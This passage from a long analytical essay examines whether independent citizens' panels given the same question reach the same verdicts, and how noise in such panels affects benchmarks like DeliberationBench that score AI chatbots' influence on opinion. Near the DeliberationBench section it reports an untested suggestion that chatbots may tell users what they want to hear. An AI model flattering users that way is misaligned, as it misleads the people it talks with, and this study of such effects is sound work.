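World Wide Views on Global Warming avoided most of the procedural differences that complicate the other comparisons. On 26 September 2009, ten weeks before the United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, the Danish Board of Technology coordinated 44 panels in 38 countries, with about 100 people on each and about 4,000 in total. Participants all read the same booklet, watched the same films and chose from the same prepared answers.

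Worldwide, 91% of participants considered it urgent to reach a deal at the summit, and about 89% wanted rich countries to cut their emissions by at least 25% by 2020. As with Meta's pooled results, percentages this high limit how much the panels could have disagreed. If all 44 panels were the same size, at most seven could have lacked a majority who considered a deal urgent, and at most nine could have lacked a majority for the emission cuts.

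This is strong agreement across very different countries, and no other exercise of its time had as many matched panels. The agreement is again about direction, because "at least 25%" combines people who wanted a cut of 25–40% with people who wanted more than 40%, and a treaty has to specify a number. The worldwide percentages could also hide wide differences between panels, such as 55% in one and 100% in another.

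The common materials may have produced some of the agreement, as with any matched panels. The booklet relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, so every panel began from the same account of the danger. That was a reasonable choice, but the result shows what people in 38 countries thought after reading that account.

### Which agreement should impress anyone?

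Across the four topics, panels mostly agreed on which way policy should move but often disagreed on the design. Some of this difference would be expected even if deliberation worked equally well on both questions, because agreement by chance is less likely when there are more options. If three assemblies chose at random between keeping an electoral system and changing it, all three would agree one time in four. The Dutch teachers divided electoral systems into five families, and three assemblies choosing at random among those would all agree one time in 25.

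Another, better reason is that several designs can serve the same values, so people who agree on what they want may not strongly prefer one. STV and MMP both offer proportional results and some local representation, so one weekend of persuasive arguments can decide between them. Assisted dying is different. Limiting it to the terminally ill excludes people whom a broader law would help, so even people who all voted yes are disagreeing about values when they disagree about that limit.

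Assemblies agree that something should change partly because of when governments call them. Fournier and colleagues, quoted by French, advise holding one only when there is already a fairly broad consensus that a problem exists. The Dutch cabinet turned to its assembly after the usual routes to electoral reform had all failed. Few governments would spend this much money reviewing a rule that hardly anyone complains about, so assemblies have considered few questions on which they might have backed the status quo.

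The people who accept the invitation may lean towards change too. Ontario's electoral office sent more than 120,000 letters and received 7,033 positive replies, or about 6%. Rose thinks that a letter about examining electoral reform may have attracted people who wanted reform, although some of the eventual members were initially against it. Of the assembly's 103 members, 16 voted for the old system, while 63% of referendum voters rejected the proposed replacement. Some of that gap presumably reflects the members' eight months of learning, but nobody knows how much. If every assembly attracts reformers, assemblies in different countries will agree without representing their publics.

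Famous cases add a further problem. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* counts well over 700 assemblies since British Columbia's, and very few of them appear in comparisons like these. Suppose that on every topic each panel has an 80% chance of siding with its public's considered majority, as a jury of 17 does when that majority is 60%. Suppose also that the publics in three countries hold identical views. The chance that all three panels agree is

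0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

Of 20 such topics, about ten would show perfect agreement and the rest would show a split. An author could make panels look consistent or inconsistent by choosing which topics to write about, while reporting every verdict accurately.

Choosing cases after their verdicts are known can bias a comparison, which should lower confidence in the lesson from electoral reform and GM food in particular. Scholars know the three electoral assemblies well because they were pioneers, and often cite them because their verdicts differed. Once the GM food reports were public, someone had to decide which panels to include and whether each report counted as precautionary. The assisted dying panels are also few, and all come from places where the law was already under debate. World Wide Views is the least exposed to this problem because its organisers fixed the questions and the countries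 before anyone voted.

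## Why do panels given the same question diverge?

Two panels drawn by lottery from the same public always differ slightly in makeup from the start. Discussion can then shrink, preserve or magnify that difference. The organisers also make dozens of choices, from the contents of the booklet to the rule for counting votes, and two teams with the same question will rarely make all the same choices.

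### Group polarisation

The best-known argument that discussion magnifies differences comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His argument rests on *group polarisation*, the tendency of a group to finish a discussion with a more extreme version of the view that most members held at the start. The name is a little misleading, because members move in the same direction as each other and away from people in other groups.

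Suppose 10 of a jury's 17 members begin mildly in favour of a charge on rush-hour traffic. The jury as a whole knows more reasons for the charge than against it, so undecided members hear mostly arguments for it. Members also want to get on with one another. According to Sunstein (2000), they become more reluctant to bring up information that might contradict the emerging consensus, which makes the later discussion more one-sided. The jury might finish 15 to 2 in favour. A second jury that started with seven supporters could shift the other way through the same process and finish 15 to 2 against.

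How much this damages repeatability depends on how evenly the public is divided. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every jury of 17 ends up unanimous for whichever side had the majority at the start. If 60% of the public supports the charge, two such juries contradict each other 32% of the time, the same rate as juries that don't polarise. But when they disagree, they report 17–0 and 0–17, where they might otherwise have reported 10–7 and 8–9. The standard deviation of the reported support rises from 12 percentage points to 40. One jury's estimate of public support is then about as precise as an estimate from 1.5 people answering independently (0.24/0.16 = 1.5).

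If 90% of the public supports the charge, almost every jury starts with a majority in favour, and polarisation makes them all unanimous. The verdicts become more alike, although they exaggerate the public's support. So polarisation makes verdicts less repeatable mainly when the public is closely divided.

### Juries that agreed about everything except the money

Punitive damages are sums that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the victim. *Punitive Damages*, a book by specialists in psychology, economics and law, reports experiments on such awards with more than 600 mock juries and more than 8,000 jury-eligible citizens. The juries tended to agree in their moral judgments of the defendant's conduct, but their dollar awards were erratic.

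Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000), in *Deliberating about Dollars*, found that individual jurors' awards varied erratically and that deliberation made awards even less predictable. Combining several people's judgments should normally give a steadier figure than asking one person, but the discussion more than offset that benefit.

Deliberation also raised the awards. Sunstein's essay *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes jurors who, before deliberating, favour awards averaging $1.5 million, with a median of $1 million. The experiments suggest that their joint award will probably be higher than most of them first had in mind. Sunstein and colleagues think this "severity shift" occurs because arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. On their scale of how severe the punishment should be, high ratings rose and low ratings fell, as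 in ordinary polarisation.

A general upward shift doesn't by itself make juries disagree, because it moves them all in the same direction. The awards are more likely erratic because they are in dollars, which have no upper limit. A rating scale has a top and a bottom, so jurors have a rough idea of what a high number means. Without those limits, two equally outraged juries might express their outrage with very different awards, one with $2 million and the other with $20 million.

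Policy panels seldom face a scale as open as this. Participants who discuss a tax usually know the present rate, and deliberative polls ask for ratings from 0 to 10. A jury that has to name a budget or an emissions target has a harder task, and I would trust it more when it says the present figure is too low than when it proposes a new one.

### Early leads that last

An *opinion cascade* can happen without any discussion when people decide one after another and can see the earlier choices. If the first few people happen to lean one way, the next few become slightly more likely to follow, and the growing lead then influences everyone after them. By the time the hundredth person decides, most of the previous 99 may have been following the first ten.

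In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) divided 4,581 people into separate "worlds" that could not see one another. Each world was rather like a matched panel. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiment in which Americans gave their party and then said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues. In eight worlds of about 230 people each, the screen showed whether Republicans or Democrats in that world had supported the statement more so far, but not by how much. People in two control worlds didn't get this information.

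For 19 of the 20 statements, the party naturally less inclined to agree became the more inclined one in at least one of the eight worlds. Republicans in one world could adopt a position Republicans in another opposed. With only 230 people in each world, chance alone could reverse a small gap between the parties. But Macy and colleagues found much larger gaps in the worlds with social influence than in the control group. If the parties had merely been expressing fixed leanings more strongly, larger gaps would have made reversals rarer.

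Gelastopoulos and colleagues work out when an early lead can last. Imagine a choice between two options, one of them somewhat more appealing. Let *d* be the difference between their chances of being chosen when they are tied. Let *M* be the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from just behind to just ahead. If M is greater than d, the less appealing option can keep a majority indefinitely, and the probability that it does is at least

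2(M − d)(1 − d) / [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M]

Suppose people choose the better option 55% of the time when the two are tied, so d = 0.1, and that a narrow lead is worth 20 points, so M = 0.2. The probability is then at least 13%. At exactly 13%, two separate worlds would finish with opposite majorities

2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.23

or 23% of the time. The formula assumes an unlimited number of participants, so a bigger panel would not remove this risk as it does the luck of the draw.

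Many early leads do not last, however. One of the experiments in the reanalysis asked mostly about matters of taste, such as which of two artworks people preferred. The researchers gave the less appealing option a false lead of about 110 choices to 10, but the other option still finished ahead on all seven questions. Across the three experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues examined, the less appealing option won in at least one world on 28 of the 29 questions where M was greater than d, but on only 5 of the 26 where M was smaller. A cascade therefore needs people to be nearly indifferent between the options or to care a great deal about what others think.

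The participants in these experiments saw tallies but never exchanged reasons. In deliberative polls, participants talk for hours but answer the questionnaire in confidence. Members of juries and assemblies exchange reasons and can also see tallies. A facilitator who asks each person in turn for a view, or calls for a show of hands halfway through, gives undecided members a tally to follow. An early lead can still disappear, as it did when British Columbia's assembly changed its preferred electoral system.

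### One murder trial, four small juries

A British experiment shows how small juries can split over identical evidence. *3D-printed models in the courtroom* (Fawcett, Ball and colleagues, 2025) examined how jurors react to a printed replica of a victim's skull. Thirteen students, all women, read the same 20-page transcript of a murder trial and handled the same model. They then deliberated in four groups for 12 to 23 minutes, and each group had to reach a unanimous verdict.

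| Jury | Members | Members who thought the defendant guilty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Not guilty |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Guilty |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Guilty |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Not guilty |

Ten of the 13 jurors thought the defendant had done it, but only two of the four juries convicted her. The two acquittals had different causes. Everyone in Jury 1 believed she was guilty, but they acquitted her because they thought the evidence fell short. One member said they had gone against their "natural instincts". They doubted the evidence partly because two of them had the impression that the technicians had made the model from photographs, though according to the transcript it came from a CT scan. Juries 2 and 3 also believed she was guilty and convicted her, so they disagreed with Jury 1 about how much proof a conviction needs.

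All three people who thought her innocent were on Jury 4. If three doubters were assigned at random to groups of these sizes, they would all land in the same group only about 3% of the time (9 of the 286 possible arrangements). This suggests that they influenced one another, especially as Fawcett and colleagues inferred jurors' individual beliefs from what they said during the deliberations. But the students joined whichever session suited their timetable, and two of the three doubters were 37 and 48, while nearly all the other jurors were about 20, so these two may have arrived with a different outlook.

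The juries were far too small and brief to show how often real panels split, and Fawcett and colleagues had little interest in the verdicts. The case still helps in interpreting the results of policy juries, because two juries with the same opinions can give opposite verdicts if one considers whether it favours a proposal and the other considers whether there is enough evidence to recommend it.

### The reply from deliberative polling

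Fishkin and his colleagues have long argued that these results come from bad discussions. Deliberative polls give members balanced materials, so that they don't depend on the arguments their own group happens to know, and assign them to tables at random, so that each table has a mixture of opinions.

Luskin and colleagues tested this on 21 deliberative polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Eleven of the polls took place in the United States and five in Britain, and most met face to face. They counted each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, giving 2,601 cases. They looked for three changes. *Homogenisation* means that members' opinions become more alike. *Polarisation* means that the group's average moves towards the nearer end of the scale. *Domination* means that the average moves towards the starting opinion of the group's more privileged members, whom they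 defined by sex, education and income. The table shows their results converted to a 0-to-10 scale.

| Change | Share of cases | Average size, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | Spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | Average moved 0.22 *away* from the nearer end |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | Between 0.15 away from the privileged and 0.08 towards them |

These changes are tiny, even though opinions did move. The average participant's answer changed by about two points in either direction, and the average for a whole poll typically moved by 0.9 points. Even this small homogenisation may have little to do with discussion. In the control groups of Meta's forums, where people only answered the questionnaire twice, the variance of opinion typically fell by 6% or 7%, according to Goyal and colleagues. On a typical spread of about 2.5 points, that is a reduction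 of about 0.08 points, more than half of what Luskin and colleagues found.

Discussion does not always drive groups to extremes, at least in deliberative polls. Fishkin invented the method and co-wrote the study, which is a reason for an outside team to repeat it, but the dataset is large and the results are far from what Sunstein's argument predicts.

Luskin and colleagues go further and conclude that participants mainly weighed arguments on their merits. They argue that social pressure should push most groups towards uniformity and extremes, whereas honest reflection should correct errors in people's first impressions. Some first impressions are too extreme because people hear mainly from their own side, and others are too lukewarm because people have hardly thought about the matter. Reflection should therefore make roughly as many groups more extreme as less extreme.

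Random drift would also produce this pattern. If each group followed its most persuasive member, about half would move towards the nearer extreme and half away from it, and the average movement would be close to zero. That matters for whether a second panel would agree with the first, because groups can differ widely even when the average is close to zero. If half of all groups moved up a point and half moved down a point, two juries that each consisted of a single group could finish two points further apart than they began. Luskin and colleagues show that the individual results cluster tightly around zero, so swings this large must be uncommon. They do not settle what explains the remaining variation.

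### How far apart do groups move?

Goyal and colleagues measured more directly how much difference a group makes. They studied *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 American event in which 617 people discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 online rooms. A language model rated each of 6,232 statements as opposing the proposal under discussion (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). The researchers then compared the average rating in each room with the change in its members' opinions on a 0-to-10 scale, controlling for their initial opinions.

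A room whose statements averaged 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal than a room whose statements averaged 1. That difference is about as large as the shift a whole deliberative poll typically produces. The pattern held slightly more weakly for the roughly 28% of members who said nothing on the topic. Support was linked to larger shifts in rooms where speakers backed it with examples or anecdotes, while new arguments made no detectable difference. Much of the chance variation between panels may therefore depend on which members have a good story to tell and which room they are assigned to.

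Part of the link probably runs the other way, because people whom the booklet had already convinced would speak in favour. The 0.8 points is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the talk's own effect.

To see what this could do to a verdict, suppose that the average rating varies between rooms with a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the whole link is causal. Rooms would then add a standard deviation of 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 points. For a jury of 17 at one table, the luck of the draw already gives a standard error of about 0.61 points, and the room raises it to

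√(0.61² + 0.4²) = 0.73

For a poll with 400 people at 40 tables, the same effect raises the standard error only from 0.125 to 0.14 points on the scale. This is the design effect again, in scale points. It explains how Sunstein and Fishkin can both be partly right. Discussion at a single table can skew its members' views, but a large poll averages over so many tables that these skews mostly cancel.

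Goyal and colleagues measured *opinion mixing*, which is how far deliberation changes the ranking of participants from least to most favourable. Their main result is that Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums produced more mixing than their control groups, on 97% and 93% of the questions respectively. This seems at first to count against group pressure altogether, because the ranking would stay the same if everyone simply moved in step.

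In the 2022 forum, about 38% of pairs of people swapped places between the two questionnaires, compared with 35% in the control group. In 2023 the figures were 34% and 31%. So most of the reshuffling happens when people answer the same questions twice without deliberating, and deliberation adds about three percentage points.

Mixing is not good evidence against group influence either. Goyal and colleagues ranked participants from all of a forum's rooms together. If discussion turned one room's members in favour of a proposal and another's against it, members of the two rooms would change places in the ranking. This would count as mixing even if the order within each room stayed the same.

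### The same jury, convened twice

Nobody can rerun a discussion with the same people and no memory of the first time, but Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, came close. Their jurors met online under pseudonyms that changed between sessions, so the same jury could return for a similar case without its members realising that they had already deliberated together.

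The juries were as consistent from case to case as individuals were. Pooling the members' opinions without discussion gave less consistent results. The juries' consistency is probably the best evidence that small-group discussion is less chaotic than the cascade experiments suggest. If early remarks set off cascades, the same people should often have reached different conclusions.

Hu and colleagues found that part of the consistency came from polarisation. Groups reached agreement by strengthening their initial majority view, which was usually the same each time because the members were the same.

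For this reason the experiment can't show whether independent panels agree. Split a jury's error into c, the effect of having these particular members, and r, the effect of what happened to go on in that session. If the public would judge both cases alike, two sessions of the same jury differ by

V₁ − V₂ = r₁ − r₂

The effect of the members, c, has dropped out. With two separate juries it stays:

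V₁ − V₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (r₁ − r₂)

If 60% of the population supports a yes-or-no proposal, random selection alone typically puts support in two juries of 17 about 17 percentage points apart. Reconvening one of the juries doesn't measure that gap, because 17 stubborn people with unusual opinions would reach the same verdict again even though a second jury could contradict them.

### What the organisers decide

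*Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013), a review of research on small groups, treats the setting of a discussion separately from its process. Organisers control much of both. An ideal experiment would vary one of their choices at a time, hold everything else fixed, and run several panels for each version, but very few people have done this. Luskin and colleagues say there is little systematic evidence on the effects of particular design features.

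No experiment seems to have given different briefing booklets to otherwise matched panels. Meta's forums had control groups, but comparing them with the deliberators measures only the combined effect of the booklet and the discussion.

The evidence on *witnesses* is nearly as thin. The Scottish wind farm juries met in different towns, so they don't make a controlled test. The closest experimental evidence comes from the courtroom, where *Punitive Damages* found that the amount the plaintiff requested influenced the juries' awards. Policy witnesses might have a similar effect. If one panel's witness mentioned a 40% cut in emissions and another's mentioned 25%, the panels could choose different targets even after weighing the same arguments. Clarity may matter too, since one more sentence about the CT scan might have removed one of the doubts of Fawcett's first jury.

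The damages experiments allow a proper comparison of *answer options*, because they measured opinion both as a rating and as a sum of money. The same juries looked consistent on one measure and erratic on the other. An organiser can therefore make two panels appear to agree or disagree by choosing the kind of answer they have to give.

Researchers varied the *order of topics* in at least one deliberative poll, in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the groups began with the expansion of the local airport and half with a plan for towns to share tax revenue. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues, who published the results in 2010, used this design to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the rest of the event. Discussion changed opinions on revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, much more than opinions on the airport. This suggests that panels have the most room to diverge on unfamiliar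 questions, where the event supplies most of what members know, though it provides little evidence about whether the order of topics alters the final verdict.

The *decision rule* can matter even if it has no effect on what anyone thinks. Suppose again that 60% of the public supports a proposal. A jury of 17 will give it a simple majority 80% of the time, but will give it a two-thirds majority, or 12 votes, only 26% of the time. The chance that two juries announce opposite results is then

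| Rules | Chance of opposite results |
|---|---|
| Both need a simple majority | 32% |
| Both need two-thirds | 39% |
| One needs a simple majority, the other two-thirds | 64% |

Using different rules doubles the rate of disagreement between juries whose members vote in the same way. The New Zealand and Jersey juries on assisted dying also used different rules.

A decision rule may also change the discussion. Luskin and colleagues argue that a group that must reach a joint decision, especially a consensus, has a reason to indulge whichever side is ahead. They note a lack of evidence on design, with the notable exception of an experiment by Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker. The researchers assigned small groups to decide either by majority or unanimously, and varied the number of women in each. When women were in the minority, they spoke far less than their share under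 majority rule, but much closer to it when the group had to be unanimous. Two panels with the same members could therefore hear different arguments because they had different voting rules.

Interim votes are the remaining choice with some experimental evidence, though only from outside deliberation. Macy's worlds differed from their controls only in a line on the screen showing who was ahead, yet this widened the gap between the parties and made its direction unpredictable. Organisers of deliberative polls discourage votes and shows of hands before the final questionnaire. A jury that writes joint recommendations has to test opinion along the way, but it could use secret ballots and keep the count from its members until the end.

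### What organisers should report

When two panels disagree, an outsider can look for the cause only if both organisers kept good records. Frost and colleagues describe what such records might contain in their Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI). It turns the OECD's criteria for deliberative processes into 77 items, which evaluators check against a juror questionnaire, session transcripts and the organisers' documents. Many of the items concern the choices above, covering whether jurors thought the question was biased, whether facilitators tried to influence them, who chose the evidence, whether everyone had an equal chance to speak and how the jury reached its decision.

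Frost and colleagues applied the framework to the 2023 Australian jury on AI in health care, which they had organised. They found evidence that the jury met 67 of the items. Six others came too late to include in the jurors' questionnaire, and one did not apply. The jury failed the remaining three, which all concerned who had shaped the process. The organisers had not published the names of the expert group that influenced the design or told jurors who chose the evidence. The people who chose it had not publicly declared their conflicts of interest.

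Frost and colleagues deserve credit for being frank about these failures, since three of the four people who did the scoring had helped to run the jury. But the missing facts are the ones an outsider would most need to guess whether another team would have presented a different case. In the questionnaire, nearly a third of the jurors also felt short of time, and six of the 28 commented that some people talked more than others.

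C-JuRI assesses one jury at a time, so a good score doesn't mean a second jury would reach the same verdict. Two juries could satisfy all 77 items with different booklets and different experts. Jurors answer one item on whether the witnesses represented a broad range of perspectives, but they can't easily judge this without knowing whom the organisers left out.

None of the items requires a record of who sat at which table, how each table's opinions changed or the results of any interim votes. Without these records, a researcher can't tell whether one persuasive table swayed the panel or the panel moved as a whole. The organisers normally have most of this information already and could easily publish it without names. A list of the witnesses they considered but did not invite would probably be more informative, though more embarrassing to publish.

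## How does disagreement between panels affect the scoring of AI models?

Researchers who score AI models against a deliberative poll use one panel's opinions as the answer key. A second panel would have produced a somewhat different key, so a model's score depends partly on which panel the researchers used.

### A poll as an answer key

Hewitt and colleagues built DeliberationBench from four American deliberative polls:

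| Poll | Participants | Proposals in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and benefits, 2019 | 523 | 9 |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 |
| Chatbots (Meta's forum), 2023 | 393 | 36 |

The summary table lists only 34 chatbot proposals, but the full list has 36, which brings the total to the stated 65. More than half of the benchmark therefore depends on the smallest panel.

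For the other half of the comparison, they recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, sent the chatbot between two and ten messages, and then rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, a control group, chatted about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

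The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the political ones (p = 0.02), but not for either in the control group.

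One difference was that deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans on the political proposals by 0.31 points, while talking to a chatbot left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

DeliberationBench relies on a single panel for each proposal. In a blog post about the benchmark, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that they "have to assume" another random sample would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. They would like developers to report DeliberationBench results when releasing new models, so the assumption could matter well beyond one study.

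### How noise weakens a correlation

Suppose a chatbot moves opinion on every proposal exactly as deliberation would move the whole public. Its shifts would still have a correlation below 1 with those in a real poll, because the poll's shifts include error. This error is unrelated to the chatbot's shifts, so on average it adds nothing to the association between the two sets of shifts. But it increases the spread of the poll's shifts, which lowers the correlation because a correlation divides the association by the spread.

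Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reference × reliability of model measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation between proposals that is not noise. If the reference has a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect chatbot that researchers measured without error would score only

1 × √(0.6 × 1) = 0.77

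Hewitt and colleagues also note, without using the formula, that noise in both the polls and their own experiment weakens the correlation, so the real association is probably stronger than the measured one.

The noise on the chatbot side is larger than 4,088 participants might suggest. About 256 people discussed each topic with a chatbot, or roughly 43 per model. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is plausible given that the average change on the chatbot proposals was 1.30 points in either direction. Suppose also that true shifts vary between proposals with a standard deviation of 0.28, about what the American results of 2023 suggest. The reliability of the shifts is then about 0.83 for the six models together, but only 0.45 for a single model. With a reference reliability of 0.6, the highest score a single model could expect is

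√(0.6 × 0.45) = 0.52

A model with a true correlation of 0.4 would score only 0.2 on average. Kroner Dale and colleagues treat a correlation near zero as concerning, so a developer should check how noisy the measurement is before concluding that a low score reflects a problem with the model.

The same noise makes it hard to tell the models apart. Hewitt and colleagues found no overall significant differences between models' effects on opinion, and they call the results strikingly similar. But with 43 people per model, two models would have to differ by about 0.8 points on a proposal for the difference to be significant, which is larger than nearly every shift in the 2023 forum. The null result in the control group is also weaker evidence than it appears, because that group had only about 85 people per topic.

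### How much would more panels help?

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k matched panels, each with reliability R:

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For two panels with a reliability of 0.6 each, this is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

| Panels averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
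| 3 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The second panel helps most, and it also lets researchers estimate R instead of assuming it. If two panels are drawn from the same public and their errors are independent, the correlation between their results is an estimate of R.

Without a second American panel, the reliability of the 2023 shifts has to come from the published figures. Across the 36 chatbot proposals in the benchmark, the American shifts that Chang and colleagues report have a variance of 0.098. A standard error of about 0.15 per shift accounts for 0.0225 of that, so

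reliability = 1 − 0.0225/0.098 = 0.77

This figure is optimistic because 0.15 leaves out anything that moved the whole panel together. If the event added as much variance again, reliability would fall to 0.54, so the illustrative 0.6 is a reasonable guess.

Excluding the two proposals that would let chatbots act without telling the user lowers even the optimistic estimate to 0.59. The American shift was not significantly different from zero on 21 of the 36 proposals, so the answer key for more than half of this part of the benchmark does not reliably show which way deliberation moved people.

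### One benchmark item in four countries

One of the 36 items asks about people who use a chatbot to help with their relationships. Participants placed themselves on a scale between allowing this "even if the other person or people do not know" and allowing it only if they do. Higher numbers mean more support for disclosure. The same item went to all four national panels in 2023:

| Panel | Final average | Chose "only if others know" | Shift, participants | Shift, control group | Difference |
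|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 6.83 | 63% | −0.29 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| Germany | 7.44 | 70% | −0.25 | −0.27 | +0.02 |
| Brazil | 7.03 | 65% | +0.32 | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| Spain | 7.31 | 71% | +0.42 | +0.28 | +0.14 |

If Chatbot A moves its users 0.3 points towards disclosure and Chatbot B moves its users 0.3 points away from it, the choice of panel determines which chatbot is scored as influencing people the way deliberation does. It is A when the benchmark is the Spanish or Brazilian panel, which moved towards disclosure, and B when it is the American or German panel, which moved away from it. Only the Spanish panel's shift was statistically significant.

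DeliberationBench uses the American panel, so it would score B higher on this item. Yet 63% of that panel ended up supporting disclosure, so B would be moving its users away from the majority view.

Two neighbouring items make the American result look even less dependable. Support for letting people use chatbots in relationships *without* the other person knowing fell by 0.20 points, a move towards disclosure. Support for allowing it *only* if the other person knows rose by 0.01. Chatbot A would therefore agree with the American panel on the question about secret use but disagree with it on the one offering a choice between secrecy and disclosure.

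In every country, the control group, which did not deliberate, shifted in the same direction as the participants and by a similar amount. None of the four differences between participants and controls is statistically significant. The gap between the Spanish and American shifts is probably too large for chance in who was selected to explain, but there is little sign that deliberation caused it.

One item has little effect on a correlation across 65 proposals, but it matters more when someone examines items individually, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend for large differences between a model's influence and a poll's. An investigator should check whether the poll's own shift would remain after a comparison with its control group before looking for a fault in the model.

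### Level, shift or majority?

Researchers can score a model against three parts of a verdict. They can ask whether it reproduces the panel's final ratings, whether it moves people as deliberation did, or whether it sides with the panel's majority. The American figures for the chatbot proposals show how much the choice matters:

| Target | Estimated reliability | Highest correlation for a perfect model |
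|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Shift minus the control group's shift | 0.33 | 0.57 |

Final averages are by far the most robust target for scoring models, because they range from 2.76 to 7.67 and an error of 0.15 hardly changes their order. They are also a poor test of deliberation, because the American averages from before the event correlate at 0.97 with those from after it. A model that had only learned the results of an ordinary opinion poll would therefore score almost as well as one that could predict what people think after careful discussion.

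Shifts are closer to what DeliberationBench is meant to measure. Subtracting the control group's shifts is better still in principle, because it removes changes that would have happened anyway. But it also adds the control group's sampling error, and about two-thirds of the result is noise. Isolating the effect of deliberation therefore requires large control groups as well as large panels.

A majority label is reliable when the result is lopsided but less so near 50%. In the American panel, 51.7% wanted chatbots to be as human-like as possible if the user knows, and 52.7% would let entertaining characters give answers that some people find offensive. If exactly those shares of the whole public agreed, a second panel would fail to find a majority about 29% of the time on the first proposal and 19% on the second, allowing for discussion groups. A scoring rule that marks "yes" right and "no"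 wrong on such proposals doesn't account for this uncertainty.

### When noise changes the ranking

Scores that are too low might not matter if the best model still came first. Suppose researchers penalise a model by the squared distance between its shift, m, and the panel's shift, which equals the true shift μ plus an error e. Averaged over many possible panels, the penalty is

(m − μ)² + variance of e

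Every model's penalty contains the same variance, so noise in the reference does not favour any of them on average.

With one panel, though, the error doesn't average out. For two models with shifts a and b, the difference between their penalties is

(a − μ)² − (b − μ)² − 2e(a − b)

and the last term can reverse the order. Say deliberation would really leave opinion where it was, while Model A moves users up by 0.3 points and Model B moves them down by 0.2. B is closer to the truth. But if the panel reports any rise above 0.05 points, A gets the smaller penalty. With a standard error of 0.15, that happens 37% of the time.

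Adding proposals helps because errors on different proposals partly cancel, though they cancel less when the proposals come from one event. Recruiting more people to talk to the models wouldn't help, since each person would be compared with the same flawed number.

Noise can also bias a ranking systematically, for example when researchers measure some models more precisely than others. If two models have the same true correlation of 0.8, but researchers test one on 43 people per topic and the other on 400, the first would score about 0.42 and the second about 0.58 under the earlier assumptions. Comparing correlations from different panels has the same problem if one panel is noisier.

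Scores are also biased when a model has learned the reference panel's errors. The panel's published results can end up in a model's training data, or a developer could tune a model to match them. Such a model would score better than one that predicted the public's considered opinion perfectly, because it would also reproduce the panel's errors. Hewitt and colleagues say developers should not use their benchmark as a training target, though mainly because a model might influence people in a better way than a deliberative poll does.

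### Simulated deliberation against a real poll

Testing every new model on thousands of people is expensive, so Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to develop simulated users for a first check. Other researchers have tried to simulate the deliberation itself, which raises the question of how well the simulation matches a real panel.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, September 2026) tested six language models against a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. Its 471 participants considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Among those who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the materials, and 59.2% after the final three-day session.

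For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The simulated citizens read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. All six models ended with a majority for *halting* construction. Support for resuming ranged from about 31% to 49%.

The debates also seem to have had little effect on the result. In another version, each simulated citizen saw only its own earlier statements, and the final shares were within nine points of those from the debates. The same argument changed fewer minds when the researchers attributed it to another participant than when they gave no source.

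Jang and colleagues' margins of error account for some of the noise in their reference. They calculated these margins by repeatedly resampling the simulated groups and the 471 real respondents, which captures chance variation from sampling but not the effects of the discussion groups or the event.

Their main finding holds even with a larger allowance for the panel's sampling variance. The closest model finished 10.1 points below the real panel. If discussion groups multiplied that variance by 1.45 and the event then doubled it, the model would still be about 2.4 standard errors below the panel.

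The allowance matters more in another version of the experiment, where the researchers told each simulated citizen its real counterpart's opening opinion. Most of the models then finished between 51% and 54%. The published margins already include the real result for two of them. The wider allowance would include it for at least two more, GPT-6-sol and Claude-Haiku-5.5, which are misses under the published margins. The simulated citizens mostly took the side the researchers gave them, so this improvement doesn't show that the models had learned to deliberate.

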